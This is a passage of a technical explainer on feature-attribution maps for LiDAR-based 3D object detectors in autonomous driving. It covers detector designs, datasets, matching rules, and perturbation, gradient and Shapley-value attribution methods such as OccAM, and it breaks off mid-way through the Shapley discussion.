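# Feature-attribution explanations for LiDAR-based 3D object detectors in autonomous driving

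## How a LiDAR detector works and what an attribution map is

A self-driving car must locate other cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Many such vehicles carry a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its pulses hit. A neural network called a 3D object detector takes these measurements and outputs a box around each object it finds, with a class (such as "car") and a confidence score. The network learns its weights from labelled examples, so engineers don't write the rule for placing a box, and they can't find one by reading the weights.

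Feature attribution is a set of techniques for working out which parts of an input a particular output depended on. For a LiDAR detector, the result is an attribution map, which gives each measured point a score for how much it contributed to one box. The scores are usually drawn as colours, and many papers call the result a saliency map. Researchers first built these techniques for image classifiers and only later applied them to LiDAR detectors. In *OccAM's Laser* (2022), Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues presented what they believed to be the first method that scores individual points for such a detector. Engineers want the maps for debugging. A more ambitious use is as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The strength of that evidence depends on details of the sensor, the network and the method that produced the map.

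Take a car parked 20 m ahead, which the detector has boxed with a confidence of 0.9.

### From laser pulses to points

A spinning LiDAR fires pulses along a fan of beams while it turns about a vertical axis. Each pulse that comes back yields a point with three coordinates and an intensity. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) defines intensity as the strength of the return. It depends partly on how reflective the surface is. One full turn is a sweep, and its points form a point cloud. The cloud is an unordered set, and its size changes from sweep to sweep because a pulse that meets nothing in range leaves no point.

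*Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, describes a typical research sensor with 64 beams spread over 26.8 degrees vertically. It turns ten times a second and records about 120,000 points per turn. That is roughly 2,000 pulses per beam per turn, or one every 0.18 degrees. On a surface that faces the sensor squarely, neighbouring pulses land $r\tan(\alpha)$ apart, where $r$ is the distance and $\alpha$ is the angle between them. At 20 m, they are about 6 cm apart horizontally and 15 cm apart vertically, so a car 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m tall, seen from behind, gets roughly 260 points. At 40 m it gets about 65, because the number of points falls with the square of the distance. The front of the car gets almost none at either distance.

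A camera would record the paint, the number plate and the lights. LiDAR points carry less of this semantic information but locate surfaces very accurately (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). The sensor above has a distance error of about 2 cm.

### From points to boxes

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector simple enough to follow from end to end. The detector divides the ground into a grid of cells 16 cm on a side and groups the points above each cell into a pillar, a column that spans the full height of the scene. Other detectors use voxels, small cells that divide up the height as well. With the 64-beam sensor, only 6,000 to 9,000 pillars, about 3% of the grid, contain any points. If the back of the parked car were a flat vertical panel, its 260 points would fall in about ten pillars, and points from the bumper and rear window would share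 the same pillars.

A small network then converts the contents of each pillar into 64 numbers. The network takes nine values for each point: its coordinates and intensity, its offset from the average position of the points in the pillar, and its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. It processes each point separately and keeps, for each of the 64 features, only the largest value that any point in the pillar produced. Writing these features back to each pillar's place on the ground grid produces a bird's-eye view (BEV) of the scene. Lang and colleagues call this a pseudo-image because it is laid out like an image but has 64 channels instead of three colours.

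The remaining steps are the same as in ordinary image detection. Layers of 2D convolutions compute new features for each cell from the features of its neighbours, at progressively coarser resolutions. The network then resizes the coarse and fine results to the same resolution and stacks them. A detection head turns the stack into boxes. At every position it starts from anchors, which are template boxes of fixed size. The car template is 3.9 m long, 1.6 m wide and 1.5 m high, and comes in two orientations at right angles. For each anchor, the head outputs class scores and corrections to the position, size and heading. The published settings produce roughly 110,000 car anchors per sweep, the great majority of them over empty road or areas with no points.

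Several neighbouring anchors around the parked car will score high and yield almost the same box. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score and deleting any other that overlaps it too much. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the volume two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together (or the same ratio of areas, seen from above). PointPillars uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. One box remains for the parked car, with the class "car" and the score 0.9.

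In the PointPillars implementation used in *XC* (Gu, Abdelzad and Czarnecki, 2022), that score comes from a separate "this class or not" output for each class, with a value between 0 and 1. A car score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean that nine out of ten boxes with that score contain a car.

### The detectors and datasets that recur

Attribution studies keep returning to PointPillars, which processes 62 sweeps a second, and to three relatives of it.

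*SECOND* (Yan, Mao and Li, 2018) divides space into voxels 20 cm across and 40 cm tall. It processes them with sparse convolution, which skips locations that have no input nearby. Only about half a percent of the voxels hold points, so this greatly reduces computation. The network then collapses the height dimension and passes the resulting BEV features to an anchor-based head much like the one in PointPillars.

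*PV-RCNN* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2019) detects objects in two stages. First, a voxel network proposes boxes. The detector then picks a few thousand keypoints spread across the point cloud and gives each one features from the voxels, raw points and BEV grid around it. The second stage uses the keypoint features around each proposed box to correct its position and confidence, which recovers detail that the voxel network lost when it reduced the resolution eightfold.

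*Center-based 3D Object Detection and Tracking* (Yin, Zhou and Krähenbühl, 2020) introduces CenterPoint, a detector that does not use anchors. Its head produces a heatmap over the BEV grid for each class. Each peak marks the centre of an object, and the network predicts the object's size, height and heading at that point. An optional second stage takes features from the box's centre and the middles of its four sides, because the sensor often hits only the side of a car. This stage predicts how well the box fits, and the final confidence is the square root of the product of that prediction and the peak's value. A confidence of 0.9 for a car from two-stage CenterPoint therefore combines confidence that the object is a car with confidence that the box is in the right place, and an explanation of the score has to account for both.

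All four designs date from 2018 to 2020, and researchers still use them. *LiDAR Sensor Parameter Augmentation and Data-Driven Influence Analysis on Deep-Learning-Based People Detection* (2025), for example, covers both SECOND and PV-RCNN. But the field has moved to larger models and datasets. *STELLAR* (2026) trains 3D detection models of up to 500 million parameters on more than 50 million driving examples. The attribution maps discussed by Schinagl et al. and Gu et al. come from far smaller networks.

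Three public datasets supply nearly all the test material. The counts of points and labelled sweeps below are those that Sun and colleagues compiled.

| | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in | Karlsruhe | Boston, Singapore | San Francisco, Phoenix, Mountain View |
| Beams of the main LiDAR | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| Average points per sweep | 120,000 | 34,000 | 177,000 |
| Labelled sweeps | 15,000 | 40,000 | 230,000 |
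| Rule for a correct car | IoU of 0.7 | centre within 0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m | IoU of 0.7 |

KITTI is the oldest and narrowest of the datasets. Geiger and colleagues recorded it in daylight on a few days in autumn 2011 and labelled only objects in the forward camera's view. PointPillars follows the common practice of discarding every KITTI point outside that view, so a detector trained this way is never trained on labelled cars behind the vehicle. KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation* lists 7,481 training sweeps and 7,518 test sweeps for the 3D benchmark.

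### When a detection counts as right

An evaluator scores a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that human annotators drew. A detection that matches a real object is a true positive. A detection that matches nothing is a false positive, and a real object without a matching detection is a missed object. All three depend on what counts as a match and on the confidence below which the evaluator ignores a box.

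KITTI's *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists. Waymo's official 3D metrics use the same thresholds for vehicles and pedestrians. The car threshold is stricter than it sounds. If the detector gets the parked car's size and heading exactly right but places the box 30 cm too far to one side, the IoU for a car 1.6 m wide is 1.3/1.9, or 0.68. The evaluator then records a false positive and a missed object, even though the detector found the car. The same box could be off by almost 70 cm along the car's length and still pass.

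The same position error lowers IoU more for small objects. Caesar and colleagues observe that a pedestrian or bicycle detected with a small position error can have an IoU of zero, and partly for this reason nuScenes matches boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. The same detection can therefore be a true positive under one dataset's matching rule and a false positive under another's. In any study that compares attribution maps of true and false positives, the matching rule determines which detections belong to each group.

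False positives are also common in a detector's raw output. Gu and colleagues ran three PointPillars models on 3,769 KITTI sweeps and got about 67,000 boxes from each, or about 18 per sweep. Only 23% of the boxes were true positives, and only 7% of those labelled "pedestrian" were. The class score alone separated true positives from false ones very well, so a confidence threshold removes most false positives in practice.

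Other objects have very few LiDAR points on them. The harder of Waymo's two difficulty levels includes every labelled object with at least one point. A detector can miss such an object because there is too little data, even if there is no fault in how it processes the data for an explanation to reveal.

### One score per point

Schinagl and colleagues give the definition in a form that fits any detector. Let the point cloud be $X = \{x_1, \dots, x_M\}$, where each point $x_j$ consists of three coordinates and an intensity. The detector $F$ turns $X$ into a set of detections, and $d_k$ is one of them: a box with its class and confidence. An attribution map for $d_k$ is a list of numbers

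$$\Psi_k = \{\psi_{k,1}, \dots, \psi_{k,M}\},$$

one for each point, where $\psi_{k,j}$ is the contribution of point $x_j$ to the detection $d_k$. The map belongs to a single detection. A sweep with 120,000 points and 18 boxes has 18 maps, each with 120,000 scores, and a point on the parked car's bumper has a score in all of them, including the map for a cyclist across the street.

Methods define "contribution" differently, so a red patch in one paper's figure may have no counterpart in another's. Schinagl and colleagues measure the effect on the whole detection, box and confidence together. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) can do that too, or measure the effect on a single attribute, such as the car's predicted height. Gu and colleagues score the cells of the pseudo-image rather than individual points, so the bumper and the rear window above it share one value. Their scores are positive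 for features that raised the score for "car" and negative for features that lowered it.

Attribution methods fall into three families. Perturbation methods remove parts of the point cloud, rerun the detector, and give high scores to the points whose presence preserves the detection. Gradient methods work backwards through the network to compute how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input value. Activation methods weight the network's intermediate features by their relevance to the chosen box and project them back onto the points.

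Suppose an engineer makes an attribution map for a parked car, and the high scores sit on its two rear corners while the road around it stays near zero. This offers limited reassurance, since it suggests that the detector based the box on the car's own surface. If half the total score lay on the next car in the row, or on the kerb, the network may have learned that things in a line beside a kerb are parked cars. The engineer could check this by testing it on a car standing alone in an open lot. Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found noticeable scores outside the box of the detected object. For a false positive, such as a box around a hedge, the map can show which part of the hedge triggered the detection.

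Checking whether the box is correct requires the annotator's label, because a hedge mistaken for a car can produce a map as tidy as a real car's. The map also doesn't justify the figure of 0.9. It marks the corner points as important but doesn't show why, which could be their shape, intensity or number. It covers only one sweep, and at 40 m, with a quarter of the points, the same network may depend on something else. Pulses that never returned have no points to carry scores, even if the empty space they left helped the detector find the edge of the car. If the detector misses a child standing behind the car, there is no detection $d_k$ to start from, and the car's map won't show the engineer why the child was missed.

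## Why these detectors are hard to explain

Three kinds of method for explaining image classifiers are hard to apply to LiDAR detectors because they rely on evenly spaced pixels, a fixed input size and an output of one score per class. A LiDAR detector takes a varying number of unevenly spaced points and outputs a set of 3D boxes. Occlusion methods cover a patch of the image with grey, run the network again and record how far the score for a class such as "dog" falls, then repeat this for every patch to produce a map. Gradient methods calculate how the score changes with each pixel. Activation methods take a coarse grid of features from late in the network and enlarge it to the size of the image.

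### Distant objects have few points

For a LiDAR with 0.2° between pulses in both directions, the spacing $r\tan(\alpha)$ is 3.5 cm at 10 m and 17.5 cm at 50 m. The number of points on one square metre that faces the sensor is then

$$\left(\frac{1}{10\tan 0.2^\circ}\right)^2 \approx 820 \text{ at 10 m}, \qquad \left(\frac{1}{50\tan 0.2^\circ}\right)^2 \approx 33 \text{ at 50 m}.$$

In a point cloud, a distant car keeps its full size in metres but has fewer points, whereas in a photograph the car shrinks and its pixels stay equally dense. Masking a patch of fixed size therefore removes far more points from a near car than from a distant one. Suppose a perturbation method divides the scene into 20 cm cells and keeps a random 15% of them. The square metre at 10 m still has about 120 points, nearly four times as many as the one at 50 m had before masking, while the one at 50 m now has five.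 The detector will probably find the near car and miss the far one under almost every mask, so the engineer learns little about which cells mattered for either car.

The difference between near and far cars is smaller when measured in filled voxels instead of points. Schinagl and colleagues found that a car at 10 m in KITTI fills, on average, only about four times as many 20 cm voxels as a car at 50 m. Near voxels hold far more points than they need to count as filled. If pulses were 0.2° apart in both directions, a 20 cm square of facing surface would get about 33 points at 10 m and still get one at 50 m, so the number of filled voxels would hardly fall. But the beams of KITTI's sensor are roughly 0.4° apart vertically. At 50 m, this puts its rows of points about 37 cm apart and leaves almost half the rows of voxels empty.

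When Schinagl and colleagues kept every voxel with the same probability, they got informative attribution maps only within a narrow range of distances. Their method therefore keeps a larger share of distant voxels.

Objects also lose points when something blocks the sensor's view of them. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports results for a training-free detection pipeline on about 122,000 labelled objects, grouped by distance and occlusion. The pipeline placed a box within 4 m of 96% of near, fully visible objects, but of only 33% in the worst combination of distance and occlusion. Engineers most need explanations for objects like these, which have very few points for an attribution map to score.

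### Points have no fixed neighbours

Neighbouring pixels are stored next to each other in the image array, so a program can hide a patch by selecting a block of rows and columns. This doesn't work for a point cloud, because the order of its points has no spatial meaning. Tan and Kotthaus note in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs* that points stored side by side are often far apart in space, which is also why ordinary image convolutions fail on raw points.

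Hiding points individually avoids patches but takes far too many runs. If a car door has 50 points and each mask keeps each point with a probability of one half, the chance that a mask removes the whole door is $2^{-50}$, or about one in $10^{15}$. Ahmadi, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Explainability of Point Cloud Neural Networks Using SMILE* with a single model aeroplane of 1,024 points, less than a hundredth of the number in a KITTI sweep. They used 1,000 perturbed copies to test their own method and LIME, an older one that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs. Both methods picked out the wings and tail when the points were grouped into clusters, but failed when every point was its own cluster.

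Perturbation methods have to group points, and the grouping affects the attribution map. In *XAI for Point Cloud Data Using Perturbations Based on Meaningful Segmentation*, Mulawade, Garth and Wiebel (2025) divided a model chair with a standard clustering algorithm. With 3 clusters, the top of the chair mattered most. With 12, a front corner of the seat and the bottom of one leg mattered most, although neither the chair nor the classifier had changed. They prefer to train networks that divide objects into meaningful parts, such as wings and engines. This takes a separate network and a set of labelled parts for each of their 16 categories, and the networks are only 65–80% accurate. If the classifier gets the category wrong, the program also picks the wrong network to divide the object. In a street scene, the program would try to divide a hedge mistaken for a car into a bonnet, a roof and wheels,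 which would spoil the map of a detection that an engineer would especially want to understand.

Activation methods have trouble enlarging their coarse maps to the resolution of the input. Image methods interpolate the values between coarse grid positions from the nearest ones. In SECOND, only about half a percent of the voxels hold points, so most of those neighbours are missing. Liu and colleagues therefore replace linear interpolation with a weighted average of nearby filled voxels. They also point out that image methods usually take their features from the last layers, which in these detectors form a flat bird's-eye view. A map made from those layers gives a pedestrian's head and feet the same score.

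### Gradients may not reach the points

Gradient methods need an output that changes smoothly when the input changes a little. The step that assigns points to cells does not behave this way. Along one axis, the number of a point's cell is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{x - x_l}{s} \right\rfloor,$$

where $x$ is the point's coordinate, $x_l$ is the edge of the scene, $s$ is the cell size and the brackets mean rounding down. Moving a point by a millimetre usually leaves the number unchanged and occasionally changes it by one. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the edges between cells, where it doesn't exist. Schinagl and colleagues argue that this kind of preprocessing, which they find in PointPillars among others, stops gradients from getting back to the points.

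Dividing the point cloud into cells probably does not block gradients completely in PointPillars, because the detector also feeds each point's coordinates and offsets into its first small network, and gradients can pass through those values. They would be blocked completely only in a detector that passes on nothing except whether each cell is filled. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) applies Integrated Gradients, which sums gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, to the points of objects in both PointPillars and SECOND. Such gradients leave out what happens when a point crosses into the next cell.

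PointPillars also distorts gradient-based attributions within each pillar. It keeps only the largest value of each feature, so the gradient for that feature goes entirely to the point that supplied it. If two points on a number plate produce almost the same value, one receives all of the gradient and the other receives none, even though removing either point would barely change the detector's output.

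Gu and colleagues avoid these problems by starting from the pseudo-image. They also doubt that the intermediate inputs of Integrated Gradients would be meaningful for raw points, whose number and positions vary from sweep to sweep. PV-RCNN is even harder to explain because it has further all-or-nothing steps for selecting keypoints and filtering the proposed boxes before the second stage. Schinagl and colleagues consider gradient methods difficult or infeasible for detectors this complex.

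### One box raises several questions

A classifier with 40 classes outputs 40 numbers, and explaining why it labeled an object a chair means explaining one of them. A detector outputs a varying number of boxes, each with a class, confidence score, position, size and heading. An engineer might want to know why the detector predicted a box, or why the box's heading is off by 20 degrees, and these questions can have different answers. Liu and colleagues averaged attribution maps over many cars in KITTI and found that the detector SECOND relied mainly on points at the four corners of the car to predict position, length, width and heading, and mainly on points at the top to predict height.

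Many explanation methods for images explain a class rather than an individual object. In a street with twenty parked cars, a map for the class "car" highlights all twenty. Explaining a detector requires a separate map for each box, which Liu and colleagues list as one of the main obstacles.

After a perturbation method removes some points, the detector produces a new list of boxes, with no indication of which one corresponds to the original box. The method has to pick a match and then measure how much the box has changed. Schinagl and colleagues consider IoU insufficient on its own for small changes. For example, if the heading flips by 180 degrees, the box fills the same space and the IoU stays at 1, although the predicted car now faces the other way. They therefore measure changes in position, size and heading separately. To combine these into one score, they have to decide what change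 in heading counts as much as a metre of displacement.

To apply a gradient method, the user has to choose a number to differentiate. The obvious choice is the score of the box that survives non-maximum suppression, but its gradient explains only the anchor that produced that box. The points it highlights may not be necessary for the detection, because if this anchor's score fell, a neighbouring anchor could supply almost the same box.

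### Empty space is evidence too

When a pulse returns from a surface 20 m away, it also shows that the space in between was empty. *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, Ziglar and colleagues, 2019) argues that a plain list of coordinates loses this information. An area without points may be free, because pulses passed through it, or unknown, because something blocked the view. Hu and colleagues traced a line from the sensor to every point, marked each voxel as occupied, free or unknown, and gave the result to PointPillars as an additional input. This significantly improved PointPillars' accuracy on nuScenes, so the standard version had been missing useful information about empty space.

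The standard version does use some information from empty space, because its convolutions combine each cell with the cells around it, so the pattern of filled and empty cells affects the result. In a scan, a car appears as part of a hollow shell, with a gap in the ground points where it blocked the pulses. Schinagl and colleagues found that PointPillars sometimes outputs a box with no points inside it, and they used their maps to trace these detections to distinctive gaps in the ground points. A map that scores points can only colour the ground around such a gap, so a reader might conclude that the detector was responding to the road surface.

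Scoring grid cells instead of points doesn't necessarily solve this. As Gu and colleagues explain, Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline gives every zero-valued feature a score of zero. All 64 features of an empty pillar are zero, so about 97% of the cells get a score of zero, even if the detector relied on some of them being empty. A plain gradient can be nonzero in an empty cell because it measures what would happen if a feature appeared there.

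Empty space also makes it hard to remove points realistically. Deleting a parked car's points leaves a car-shaped hole in the scan, whereas if the car had not been there, the pulses that hit it would have travelled on and returned from the road or a wall behind it. Schinagl and colleagues defend removing blocks of neighbouring points by arguing that occlusion does the same in real scans. This is reasonable for the hidden object, but a real obstacle would also add its own points. When they removed every point inside the detected boxes, the detector's confidence and the overlap with the original boxes still did not fall to zero. They attribute this to features of the surroundings, which may include the outline of the hole.

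A common way to enrich training data is to paste objects from one scan into another, which can put a trailer behind a wall that should hide it. By tracing the laser pulses, Hu and colleagues could remove either the trailer's points or the part of the wall in front of them. Removing an object from the original scan is harder, because a realistic result needs points from the surfaces behind it, which the sensor never measured.

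### Why methods for CAD shapes don't carry over

Most work on explaining point-cloud networks concerns classifiers of single objects. The input is typically 1,024 points spread evenly over the surface of a computer-designed (CAD) model, and the output is one label. The most popular collection, ModelNet40, contains 12,311 such models in 40 categories. The models have no background and include every side of the object, even those a sensor couldn't reach. Ahmadi and colleagues compare nine methods, including their own, all of which were tested on ModelNet40 but only two on scans of real objects.

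Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, define a point's contribution as the increase in the classifier's loss, a measure of its error, when the point is missing. Deletion is all or nothing and has no gradient, so they imitate it by sliding the point towards the centre of the object. With their settings, the score of point $i$ is

$$s_i = -\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i}\, r_i^2,$$

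where $L$ is the loss and $r_i$ is the distance from the centre, which they define by the median coordinates of all the points. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for the whole object. The method assumes that the outer points carry the shape and that a point at the centre is uninformative.

The assumption was fairly accurate for CAD shapes. Zheng and colleagues deleted 100 points from a shape or moved the same points to the centre, and the PointNet classifier gave both versions the same label in more than 95% of cases. Deleting the 200 highest-scoring points reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 44.3%, compared with 87.7% after deleting 200 random points.

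In a street scan, the middle of an object can contain evidence. Schinagl and colleagues give the example of a driver whom the sensor picks up through the side window, which may help the detector recognise a car. The scan also misses the far side of objects, so nearly all the points on a car parked 20 m ahead lie on its rear. Their median lies there too, about two metres from the middle of the car, and moving a point towards it would only slide the point across the boot lid.

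*InfoCons* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the centre isn't neutral even for CAD shapes, since PointNet classifies 1,024 points piled up in one spot as a guitar with 99.2% certainty. It also reports that the method of Zheng and colleagues selects similar clusters of points in the corners of a shape for networks with very different designs, which suggests that the maps partly reflect the method. The factor $r_i^2$ favours corners, because a point twice as far from the centre gets four times the score for the same gradient.

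Mulawade and colleagues noticed that moving the seat and back of a chair to its centre leaves a clump of points between the legs, which can act as a new part. They instead move the points onto a random point of the remaining shape. In their aeroplane example, the choice of point made no difference to any of the 16 class scores. This is expected with PointNet, which keeps only the largest value of each feature over all points, so duplicates add nothing. Duplicates would affect PointPillars, because each point's input includes its offset from the average position in its pillar, and duplicates shift that average.

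Tan and Kotthaus delete the points, because setting their coordinates to zero or to an average leaves a clump. In *MiSS*, Xing and Lagniez (2026) replace each region with a patch from another training shape. They reject deletion because their classifiers expect a fixed number of points, and zeros because they create false points at the origin and holes in the shape. A LiDAR detector accepts sweeps of any size, so their objection to deletion doesn't apply, but deletion still leaves a hole. A replacement patch in a street scan would need the right density for its distance, and it couldn't lie in the path of pulses that returned from farther away. Xing and Lagniez's point-cloud tests use only CAD shapes, where neither condition arises, and they warn against treating their explanations as a safety certificate.

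Li and colleagues tested their method on PointPillars with KITTI data. For classifiers, they train an explanation network on the whole dataset, but this took too much computation for KITTI, so they fitted one to a single scene. They chose a nearby car that the detector had missed and specified the target by hand, because a missed car has no box to explain. The resulting map highlighted a short stretch of ground points directly under the car, and they concluded that these points caused the miss. One scene is weak evidence for a causal claim, and the map cannot show whether the detector was responding to the points themselves or to the empty space beside them.

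## Removing points and watching the detections change

Schinagl and colleagues built OccAM (occlusion-based attribution maps) for LiDAR detectors. It deletes a random part of the scan, runs the detector on the rest and measures how closely the new detections match the original box. After a few thousand runs, each point's score is the average result of the runs that included it. The method needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its gradients, so an engineer can apply it to PointPillars, to PV-RCNN or to a supplier's detector whose weights are secret. OccAM builds on methods developed for images. *Visualization of Evidence by AI Object Detection Results Using 3D Point Clouds* (Kuroki, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) likewise adapts an explanation method for 2D detectors to point clouds.

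### Random masks for images

*RISE* (2018), by Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, explains image classifiers. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), RISE makes a mask by dropping cells at random from a coarse grid, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it slightly. Multiplying the image by the mask blacks out the dropped areas. RISE runs the classifier on many such images and gives pixel $i$ the score

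$$a_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x \odot M)\, M_i]}{\mathbb{E}[M_i]},$$

where $x$ is the image, $M$ is the random mask, $M_i$ is its value at pixel $i$ and $f$ is the classifier's score for the chosen class. Enlarging the grid gives the mask soft edges, with values between 0 and 1. If all values were exactly 0 or 1, $a_i$ would be the average class score over the masks that left pixel $i$ visible.

Hiding many areas at once can reveal important features that hiding one patch at a time misses. If either of a dog's ears is enough for the classifier, covering one ear changes nothing and both ears look unimportant, but random masks sometimes cover both.

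RISE can also be run on an object detector, but *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) points out that it then explains mainly the class and not the location of the box. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) solved this with D-RISE in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. D-RISE replaces the class score with a measure of how similar the original detection is, in both class and location, to the detections in the masked image. It uses the similarity of the closest match, so it doesn't need to know in advance which new box corresponds to the old one.

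### Masking a point cloud

To adapt this to LiDAR, OccAM divides the scene into cubic voxels 20 cm across and keeps or deletes all the points in a voxel together. A car door one metre square fills about 25 voxels if the grid lines up with it. If each voxel stays with probability 0.15, the whole door disappears with probability $0.85^{25}$, or about 1.7%, which is about 50 of 3,000 masks. Choosing separately for each point whether to delete it would almost never remove the whole door.

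Before each run, OccAM rotates and shifts the grid at random, so a point doesn't always share a voxel with the same neighbours. This gives every point its own score, although close neighbours still get similar scores. If the grid were only shifted, two points 5 cm apart along one of its axes would fall in the same voxel three times out of four. The map can separate a number plate from a headlight half a metre away, but can barely separate it from the strip of bumper right beside it.

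The probability of keeping a voxel depends on its distance $r$ from the sensor. Schinagl and colleagues measured what share of the voxels around an object contain points at each distance in KITTI, and fitted a simple curve to the result:

$$\rho(r) = \frac{1}{a r^2 + b r + c}, \qquad P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}.$$

Here $\rho(r)$ is the density of filled voxels, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are the fitted constants, and $P(r)$ is the probability of keeping a voxel. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavy the masking is overall, and its value was chosen so that $P$ is 0.15 at 25 m. $P$ is about four times as high at 50 m as at 10 m, to match the fourfold difference in filled voxels.

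With this rule, the average similarity hardly changed with distance, but it fell steeply with a fixed probability. The same set of masks can therefore be used for every object in the scan.

But the rule only corrects for distance. A car 8 m away that is mostly hidden behind a van may have as few points as a car at 50 m, yet OccAM masks it as heavily as a fully visible car at 8 m. Most masks then erase it, and those runs don't show which points mattered. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues list this as a limitation in *Supplemental Material for OccAM's Laser* and recommend adjusting $\lambda$ for such objects individually. They had to do this for the boxes with no points inside, where they doubled the probability to 0.3 at 25 m. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van may need the same adjustment, so engineers can't trust every map OccAM produces with a single setting.

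### Scoring the surviving box

Let $d$ be the original detection and $\tilde d_1, \tilde d_2, \dots$ the detections in a masked scan. OccAM compares $d$ with each of them and keeps the highest similarity:

$$S = \max_l\, s(d, \tilde d_l), \qquad s = s_\text{class}\, s_\text{overlap}\, s_\text{conf}\, s_\text{trans}\, s_\text{scale}\, s_\text{orient}.$$

The table gives the six sub-scores, with made-up values for the car parked 20 m ahead in one masked scan. The detector still finds the car, but its confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.6, and the predicted box shifts by 20 cm and turns by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

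| Sub-score | Definition | Parked car |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 1 if the class is the same, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Overlap | 1 if the boxes overlap at all, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Confidence | confidence of the new detection | 0.6 |
| Translation | 1 minus the distance between the centres in metres, but at least 0 | 0.8 |
| Scale | IoU of the boxes after aligning their centres and headings | 0.9 |
| Orientation | 1 minus the difference in heading in radians, but at least 0 | 0.9 |

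The product is about 0.39. On the full scan it would be 0.9, because the confidence sub-score is the new confidence, not the change in confidence. Schinagl and colleagues chose this so that a rise in confidence after masking would not count against the detection. As a result, a detection that starts with a confidence of 0.3 will usually have low scores everywhere, and its map isn't comparable with that of a confident detection.

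These definitions also determine how much a change of heading counts relative to a change of position. A shift of one metre or a rotation of one radian (about 57 degrees) reduces the similarity to zero. The translation rule is the same for all classes, so a half-metre shift halves the similarity for both a pedestrian and a lorry, even though it matters much less for the lorry's box. Other weights would be just as defensible and would give different maps.

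Multiplying the sub-scores hides which part of the detection got worse. To see what the heading depended on, an engineer can average the orientation sub-score alone. The supplement shows attribution maps made this way for orientation, translation, scale and confidence.

### Averaging over thousands of scans

The score of point $j$ for detection $k$ is the expected similarity over all masks that keep the point. OccAM estimates it from $N$ random masks:

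$$\psi_{k,j} = \mathbb{E}\big[S(d_k, \tilde{\mathcal D}) \,\big|\, \omega_j = 1\big] \approx \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(d_k, \tilde{\mathcal D}^i)\, \omega_j^i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \omega_j^i},$$

where $\omega_j^i$ is 1 if mask $i$ keeps the point and 0 if it doesn't, and $\tilde{\mathcal D}^i$ is the set of detections in masked scan $i$. Apart from the soft edges, this is the RISE formula with similarity in place of the class score.

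Schinagl and colleagues use $N = 3{,}000$. A point at 25 m then appears in about 450 masked scans. If the similarity varies between scans with a standard deviation of 0.3, the point's average has a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{450}$, or 0.014. With 300 masks, the error would be about 0.045, enough to hide small differences between parts of a car. This fits the supplement, which reports that maps from 100 masks were very noisy, that the important regions were visible at 300, and that the quality stopped improving noticeably at around 3,000. The scores also converged when the team repeated the process for 500 detections with 20 random seeds. Convergence means that the estimate is stable, but $\lambda$ or the similarity measure could still be poorly chosen.

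Explaining PointPillars' detections in a KITTI scan takes about 50 s on average on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card. The detector runs 60 times a second and accounts for most of that time. Explaining all 3,769 validation scans would take about 52 hours on one card. With 300 masks, a scan takes about 6 s and the whole set just over 6 hours. The runs don't depend on each other, so ten cards would take about a tenth of the time. All the boxes in a scan share the same masks, so a busy street takes few, if any, more detector runs than an empty one.

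A car can't compute these maps while driving, because its LiDAR delivers a new sweep every tenth of a second. Schinagl and colleagues argue that engineers need precise maps only for a few selected cases, such as false detections. A few masks per scan are enough for an average map over many cars, because most of the noise in the individual maps cancels out.

### Points that don't matter still get a score

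Suppose a scan has only three filled voxels, A, B and C, and each stays with probability 0.5. The similarity is 1 whenever A is present and 0.2 whenever it is missing, regardless of B and C.

OccAM gives A a score of 1. To score B, it averages the similarity over the masks that keep B. Half of these masks also keep A and have a similarity of 1, while the other half have a similarity of 0.2, so B gets 0.6. C gets 0.6 for the same reason. A correctly ranks first, but B and C each score more than half as much as A even though only A matters.

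Kuroki and Yamasaki, in *Explaining 3D Object Detection Through Shapley Value-Based Attribution Map*, avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine the players joining a team one at a time in random order. Each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join, and the Shapley value is a player's average credit over all possible orders. Here the voxels are the players and the payoff $v$ is the similarity. For $n$ voxels, the value of voxel $i$ is

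$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big],$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of all voxels and $T$ runs over the sets that don't contain $i$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the voxels in $T$ have joined before $i$. A voxel that never changes the similarity has a value of zero, and the values of all voxels add up to the similarity with the full scan minus the similarity with an empty one.

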